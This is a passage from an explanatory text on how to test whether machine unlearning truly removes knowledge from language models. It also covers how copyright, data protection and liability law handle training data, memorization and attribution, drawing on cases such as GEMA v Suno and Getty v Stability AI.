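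Changes in the weights are also hard to interpret. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how unlearning changes the sensitivity of a model's loss to each weight. Across 12 methods and several models, they found that methods with similar forgetting scores could produce very different internal changes. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU changed the sensitivity by 7.1% for hazardous biology and cybersecurity texts, by 6.0% for neighboring texts the model was supposed to keep, and by 0.2% for general text. Two other methods changed it by only 0.03% for the hazardous texts.

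A change of 7.1% shows that the procedure altered something, but the model may still have the knowledge. A tiny change is a bad sign if the goal is to remove a broad ability, but it may be the right result if the goal is to untrain a few documents that taught the model nothing distinctive.

### Relearning tests

If unlearning has only blocked access to knowledge, a little further training may restore access. In a relearning test, the auditor trains the unlearned model briefly and measures how quickly the lost knowledge returns. But training on the forget set also teaches its content again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that the number of training steps is hard to interpret by itself, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need.

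Deeb and Roger's solution is to train the model on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them. For example, learning the dates of other events does not reveal whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the model gives the right year again after training on the other dates, that year must still have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger consider removal complete if the weights after unlearning are the same, apart from chance differences, as they would have been if the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948.

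They tested three methods, including RMU, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each set of facts, they trained the unlearned model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. When unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities, the model recovered at least 88% of its pre-unlearning accuracy on facts from pretraining. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for part of that figure, but most of the knowledge had clearly survived. Facts they had added by fine-tuning were harder to recover. Benchmarks such as TOFU also use facts added by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for pretraining data.

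Another solution is to give a retrained model the same extra training. Song and colleagues did this and counted only recovery beyond what the retrained model achieved. Models with higher internal access scores tended to recover in fewer steps (a correlation of −0.70). In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with common methods quickly recovered the forgotten answers. A new method slowed the recovery but did not match retraining. The comparison with a retrained model is needed in cases like the virus manual, because a model retrained without the manual but with plenty of other biology might relearn the procedures quickly, and that would not mean the developer had kept the manual.

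Extra training can sometimes restore forgotten material without including any of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless text can do this, and attributes the effect to similar sentence structure. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found recovery after unrelated training in very small models whose workings researchers can read directly. That training mostly moved the weights back along the path they had taken during erasure. But in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few relevant examples fully restored the knowledge and irrelevant ones did not. The results probably depend on the unlearning method and on how unrelated the new text is, so an auditor should try several kinds of text.

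*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests why recovery is so easy. Most unlearning methods change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity and leave the weaker ones nearly untouched. Further training easily reverses changes to the strong patterns, while changes to the weak ones last longer. A method that targets the weak patterns resisted relearning better.

If a model quickly recovers facts that the extra training could not have taught, that is the best available evidence that unlearning hid the information instead of removing it. Such recovery also matters in practice for open-weight models. Slow recovery shows only that the model resisted the particular training the auditor tried. In tests by Song and colleagues, some versions of RMU showed no more recovery than the retrained model, while others recovered about 70% of the forgotten answers, so the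 name of the method is not enough to predict the result.

Developers can also train a model to relearn slowly. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes this delay the goal of unlearning. That may remove information, or it may only make the model harder to train on the subject. Deeb and Roger's test is less vulnerable to this because it allows longer training without teaching the model the answers. A model that resists all training on a subject could still pass, though. To make the test harder to prepare for, the auditor should keep the choice of training and test questions secret until the developer has submitted the final model.

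## Accountability in copyright and data protection law

A data owner can sue if it doubts that a developer has deleted the owner's data. The owner must prove different things under different legal rules, because some rules concern the copying done for training and others concern what the finished model contains or does.

| Legal question | What the claimant has to prove |
|---|---|
| Did the developer unlawfully copy the work for training? | Presence, and often how the developer got its copy |
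| Is the model itself an unlawful copy, or does it hold personal data? | Memorization |
| Did the service give the work to users? | An output that recognizably contains it |
| What share of the revenue does the work deserve, or which dataset caused a harm? | Influence |

Presence is the easiest of the three claims to state, but a claimant without access to the corpus may not be able to prove it. Like Company, a Hungarian firm that runs web portals, sued Google for training Gemini on its articles and repeating them in the chatbot's answers. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the EU's Court of Justice. On November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises that court, recommended that it decline to answer the two about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General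 ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He also thought that training was not an "online use", the only kind of use the press publishers' right covers.

On the two questions about the chatbot's answers, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, presumes that Gemini used the articles to answer users, because Gemini can fetch web pages while it writes. For the same reason, a news story repeated in an answer is poor evidence that the model was trained on it. The opinion does not bind the court, and Szpunar calls some of his views on training provisional.

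### Four infringements by one music generator

Presence was undisputed in GEMA v Suno. GEMA is the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, and Suno is an American company whose software generates songs on request. GEMA sued over the music of five songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Suno agreed that all six works were in its training data. It had taken them from YouTube by getting around the "rolling cipher", YouTube's measure to prevent downloads.

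On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely for GEMA. The judgment, LG München I (2026), contains four separate orders.

| What Suno must stop doing | Where | What the order rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the songs to train its models | United States | Presence, and the failure of Suno's fair use defense |
| Storing the songs in its models | Germany | Memorization, inferred from the outputs |
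| Offering the models or the music service | Germany | Users' access to recognizable versions of the songs |
| Producing and distributing altered versions of the songs | Germany | The outputs themselves |

Separate orders matter because a developer could comply with one and still violate another. If Suno filtered its outputs perfectly, users would no longer receive the songs, but the models would still contain them. If it moved its models to servers outside Germany, storage in Germany would end, but the offer to German users would continue. Suno did say that it no longer kept any model weights in Germany, but the court disregarded this because Suno had raised it too late. The court added that only a binding promise backed by a penalty would have removed the risk of repetition.

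Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes the German ruling as the first in Europe to find that training entirely outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany. The court claimed jurisdiction under a German statute that lets collecting societies bring related claims in one place, then applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States. The judgment is not final.

### From a similar song to a stored copy

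Nobody at GEMA could inspect Suno's weights. The court inferred what they contained from what came out of them:

1. Suno had trained on the songs.
2. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's lyrics, title and musical style. They specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement.
3. The generated music was recognizably the original. In the verse of "Big in Japan", the court found an exact counterpart for every note. The version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" had the same tempo and key as the original and a similar melody in every part of the song.
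4. Lyrics don't determine a tune, since a composer can set the same words in many ways. The prompts therefore could not explain the match.
5. Chance could not explain it either, given the length and complexity of the music, and Suno offered no other plausible cause.

The court concluded that the models had memorized the songs. It used "memorization" to mean that training had carried over some of a work's content, not just patterns and correlations, even if the copy was incomplete or inexact. Researchers use a similar definition.

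GEMA's method has an obvious weakness. It repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times and chose the output that showed the infringement most strikingly. If a single attempt has a chance *p* of producing a convincing match by coincidence, then

chance of at least one such match in *n* attempts ≤ *n* × *p*

If *p* were one in a million, for example, 176 attempts would give at most about a 0.02% chance of a match. Repetition therefore weakens the argument little if the match is close enough to make *p* tiny. Repetition also can't explain "Mambo No. 5", which took 4 prompts, or "Rasputin", which took 8.

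But nobody measured *p*. A researcher would have run a negative control by entering the lyrics of songs released after Suno's training ended, making the same number of attempts, and asking listeners to compare the outputs with the real tunes. The control would probably change nothing for "Big in Japan", but it would be more useful for "Daddy Cool", where several notes and chords differed and the court relied partly on a shared pattern of musical question and answer. The judges decided for themselves, as average listeners, whether the songs were recognizable, and they refused Suno's request for an expert on memorization.

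They did have some outside evidence. In *Bob's Confetti*, Roh and colleagues (2025) had given Suno nonsense text that imitated the sounds and rhythm of real lyrics, and the model produced music close to the originals. Words can only lead the model to produce a particular tune if it has some record of that tune, though Suno could fairly reply that the result also shows how much the words steer the music.

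GEMA did lose part of its case because of the 176 attempts. It had argued that Suno made the songs available to the public, which under German law means that people can get them at a time of their choosing. The court rejected this argument because a user who may need 176 attempts cannot choose when to get a song. GEMA won instead on a broader, unnamed right of communication to the public. The same evidence therefore proved that the songs were stored but not that users could reliably get them, much as a passage can be memorized and still be hard to extract.

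### When stored numbers are a copy

Suno also argued that its weights held only statistics and had room for less than 1% of the training data. The court found the capacity argument irrelevant, since GEMA had never claimed that the models held all of that data. This reasoning was sound, because a model can memorize a few works almost completely and very little of the rest, as the tests on open-weight models and books showed.

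The court started from the EU's definition of reproduction, which covers copies "in any form". It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards much of the recording. In its view, a work is fixed in a model if the model can generate a recognizable version of it, even though no one can identify which weights store it.

EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns) unless the owner has opted out. Suno relied on this exception. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the court split the process into phases. Copies made while preparing the data can fall under the exception because they serve the later analysis. The exception doesn't cover a copy that remains in the model, since that copy serves no further analysis. Suno would have lost the exception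 anyway because it had bypassed YouTube's protection and so had no lawful access.

The court went further, writing that if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. This fits the evidence poorly, because memorization varies greatly between works in the same corpus and most works may leave no copy in the model. A rule applied work by work would therefore follow more naturally from the court's own reasoning.

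Much of that reasoning came from GEMA v OpenAI, which the same court decided in November 2025. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple requests for them, and OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. The court inferred memorization by comparing the outputs with the lyrics, and treated both the stored lyrics and the outputs as infringing copies. The later case extends this method from lyrics, which can be compared letter by letter, to music that only resembles the original. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

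### Why the High Court in London found no copy

One week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London seemingly reached the opposite result. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Stability accepted that some of Getty's images were in the training data.

Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in unlawful copies that someone else made. British law prohibits importing an "infringing copy" and counts an imported article as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making the weights had involved copying its pictures, so the weights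 were an infringing copy even if they contained none of the pictures.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this. She accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an "article". But an infringing copy must be a copy, and she found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's works and never had. Using the pictures in training had changed the weights without turning them into copies. (Getty won a small part of its trademark case, because some early versions had generated images with its watermarks.)

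The two courts disagree less than it appears from their results. Neither held that training on a work is enough to make the model a copy. The Munich court required evidence of memorization and said that extracting only patterns would not infringe the right of reproduction. Getty did not argue that the weights contained its images, so the High Court did not have to decide whether evidence like GEMA's would prove that they did.

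Such evidence was possible, since Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, had recovered about a hundred training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion after testing the 350,000 most duplicated ones. The finding that the model stored none of Getty's works is therefore specific to that case and does not establish that image models never store pictures.

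If Getty had taken its evidence to Munich, it would probably have lost its storage claim, because it had no outputs to match against particular photographs. The High Court, given GEMA's evidence, would have had to decide whether weights that can regenerate a song "store" it. The answer is uncertain, since an English judge might require something more like a file than a set of probabilities. This is the real legal disagreement between the two courts, though it is still only a potential one. In *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), Simmons & Simmons likewise expects results to depend heavily on the particular model and how it generates outputs.

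The Court of Appeal listed Getty's appeal for November 10, 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that week that Getty was about to argue it. Even if Getty won, the appeal would not settle whether training in Britain infringes copyright, because Getty had dropped that claim.

### The evidence missing in Bartz and Kadrey

American copyright law applies to the copying itself, so a developer needs permission to copy a book for training unless the copying is fair use. Courts judge fair use by four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work. Two federal judges in California applied these factors in June 2025.

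In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that it was fair use to train Claude on books and to scan books Anthropic had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated books. For the purposes of the ruling, he assumed that the models retained compressed copies of the authors' works. That assumption would probably have decided the case in Munich, but it did not decide this one because the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given users an infringing copy, and Anthropic had installed filters to prevent it. Researchers later extracted nearly complete books from one Claude model.

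In Kadrey v. Meta, thirteen authors sued over the training of Llama. Experts tried to get the models to reproduce the authors' books and never got more than about 50 words. This agrees with the tests that found very little of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* in Llama models. The same tests found almost all of the first Harry Potter novel in one of those models, so J.K. Rowling could have brought far stronger evidence against a model trained on the same collection of books.

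Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but limited his decision to the thirteen authors who sued, saying they had made the wrong arguments. He thought market dilution was a better argument, where a model floods the market with works that compete with the books it was trained on, but the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of it. Dilution doesn't depend on memorization, because the competing books need not copy any text from the originals. But it raises a question of influence. If a model trained without the authors' books would produce just as many competing books, then copying the authors' books did not cause the dilution.

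The Munich court distinguished both rulings when it rejected Suno's fair use defense. According to Bristows, the court reasoned that no one in the American cases had shown close reproduction or market harm, whereas Suno produced songs that were substantially similar to the originals and could substitute for them. Evidence of reproduction therefore affected even the order about training copies. Under American law, a work's presence in the training data may establish that the developer copied it, but whether the copying was lawful can depend on what the model does afterward.

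### When a model counts as anonymous

Whether a model stores its training data also matters in data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. If a model's weights contain none, the regulation doesn't apply to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data because they hold only fragments of words and the relations between them.

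The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, did not accept such a general rule. In its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, it said that regulators must assess each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in that data:

- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, including by statistical methods
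- that someone could obtain the data through queries, whether or not they meant to

The assessment must cover all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board lists attacks that developers should test, including membership inference and attempts to make the model reproduce training data. Presence alone can therefore be a privacy problem, as with the patient whose record was in a hospital model's training data.

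The Board calls for an "insignificant" likelihood but sets no numerical threshold. Suppose that one query in a million of a certain kind yields a particular person's phone number. If users send ten million such queries, the model will disclose the phone number about ten times. An auditor who sees only text outputs would need about three million such queries, none of them yielding the phone number, to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

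Opinion 28/2024 also addresses developers who collected training data unlawfully. If the model still holds personal data, that violation can affect whether anyone may lawfully use the model, and a regulator can order the developer to erase the dataset or even the model. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the regulation no longer applies to its operation, though the developer remains responsible for the original collection. The outcome depends on memorization in the finished model, as it did in Munich and London. A developer that relies on unlearning to make a model anonymous would need much better evidence than a record that it ran a deletion procedure.

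### What training-data disclosures leave out

Several of these claimants had trouble learning what was in the training data. The EU's AI Act addresses this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. The duty took effect in August 2025. On the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used, state whether they licensed data or collected it from users, and describe any synthetic data. They give the size of the training data only in very broad ranges. For text and images collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies.

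A publisher that finds its domain on the list has good evidence that the developer took something from its site, but doesn't know which pages, whether they survived filtering, or how often the developer trained on them. If the domain isn't there, the publisher has learned little, because the list omits 90% of the domains. The virus manual might be on a small university's website or in a forum post, and neither would appear. Under the template, developers also name the models that generated synthetic text, but not the documents those models rewrote, so readers can't tell whether the developer used a paraphrase of the manual.

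California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. It covers systems released since 2022 and does not require a list of domains like the European one. Developers must state the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal information, and when they collected the data. They must also explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose. This explanation comes closest to addressing influence, but it covers only the data's intended effect, and developers need not provide evidence that the data had that effect.

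Both laws therefore cover only presence, and only for whole collections. Neither requires a developer to report the results of extraction tests or of training without a given dataset. The laws are still useful to a claimant, because a named source can justify a demand in court for the corpus. They don't protect developers from liability. Suno argued that the AI Act's duties would make no sense if developers also needed licenses, but LG München I replied that the summary exists to help owners enforce their rights.

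### Paying data owners by contribution

In the Suno judgment, the court also ordered Suno to report the revenue it had earned from its infringements of four of the works. Suno trained on millions of recordings and sells monthly subscriptions alongside a free version, and none of this evidence can show how much of a ten-dollar subscription comes from a single song such as "Rasputin".

Under German law, a claimant can recover its actual loss, the infringer's profits from the infringement, or the fee that a reasonable license would have cost. To recover the license fee, the claimant must prove the infringement and a market price, but not how the song affected Suno's earnings. A claim for the infringer's profits does require some causal link. Simmons & Simmons note that damages may be difficult to quantify in such cases because the extent of the infringement and the harm is uncertain.

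Existing payments mostly avoid measuring influence as well. Anthropic settled the claims over its pirated library for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each eligible book. An author qualified because the book was in files that Anthropic had downloaded, regardless of what Claude had learned from it. In July 2026, according to Bristows, GEMA launched a licensed dataset of around 178,000 sound files that music companies can pay to use. GEMA allocates income that has no category of its own to existing categories under their usual rules.

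Paying by contribution would be different. The best-known proposal uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It imagines the documents joining the corpus one at a time and measures how much each one adds when it arrives:

Shapley value of *i* = average over all orders of [ *v*(earlier documents and *i*) − *v*(earlier documents) ]

where *v* is the value of a model trained on those documents. In the invented case of the virus manual and its duplicate, the model scored 41% with neither document, 52% with either one and 53% with both. The document that joins first adds 11 points and the other adds 1, so each has a Shapley value of 6. Together they account for the full gain of 12 points, whereas removing one document at a time would leave 10 of those points unassigned.

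This is a fairer division, but it rewards copying. If the owner of the manual posts another copy and the total gain stays at 12 points, each of the three documents receives 4, and the owner's share rises from 6 to 8. Treating copies as one item would prevent this, but someone would have to decide whether a paraphrase or a textbook on the same methods counts as a copy. The parties would also have to agree on what *v* measures, since a benchmark score does not measure revenue and could miss a document that matters greatly to a few customers.

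Calculating the values exactly would require training a model on every possible group of documents. Attribution methods avoid the retraining, but their rankings often conflict, and many of them have failed tests in which researchers removed the top-ranked data. These methods can't currently support a legal claim that one song earned a stated share of a large model's revenue. Measuring the influence of a whole collection is more realistic. A developer could train small models with and without a record label's catalog, and the developer and the label could use the difference in a negotiation, as long as they accept that a larger model might depend on the catalog more or less.

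A developer and its data suppliers can also agree in a private contract to divide a fund according to the scores of a named method. The contract can work even if the scores are incorrect, but it would be misleading to call the resulting shares each supplier's measured contribution, and suppliers would soon learn what kind of data the method favors.

### Blaming a harm on a dataset

Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant's conduct more probably than not caused the harm. Courts that deal with toxic substances sometimes translate this into statistics. If exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, then more than half of the cases among exposed people are due to the exposure, provided that it never prevents the disease. The same arithmetic works for data:

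share of harmful answers due to the dataset = (rate with it − rate without it) / rate with it

Suppose a company fine-tunes a medical chatbot and it gives dangerous advice in 12% of test conversations. When the company retrains it without one supplier's dataset, the rate falls to 5%. The dataset's share of the dangerous advice is then 7/12, or 58%, which is above the required half. If the second rate were 7%, the share would be 42% and the claim would fail. The threshold falls at 6%, so the 5% estimate has to be accurate to within a point. Repeated fine-tuning runs could provide that precision, so the evidence could meet the legal standard. For the pretraining data of a leading model, the evidence would have to come from smaller models and would be open to challenge.

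Duplicated data also make it harder to assign responsibility. If two suppliers each provided enough bad advice to produce the harm, removing either dataset alone changes almost nothing, and each supplier can blame the other. Courts have faced this problem when two fires merged and destroyed a house that either fire would have destroyed by itself, and many treat both fires as causes. To apply that rule to data, an auditor would have to test the datasets together as well as separately.

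Legislators and courts can also lighten the burden of proof. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software and apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They let a court presume a causal link between a defective product and the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. An injured person therefore usually wouldn't need to identify a dataset. The question of which data caused the defect would arise later, if the developer tried to recover its losses from the data supplier. It would be reasonable to make the developer prove that claim, since it is the party that holds the corpus and can retrain the model.
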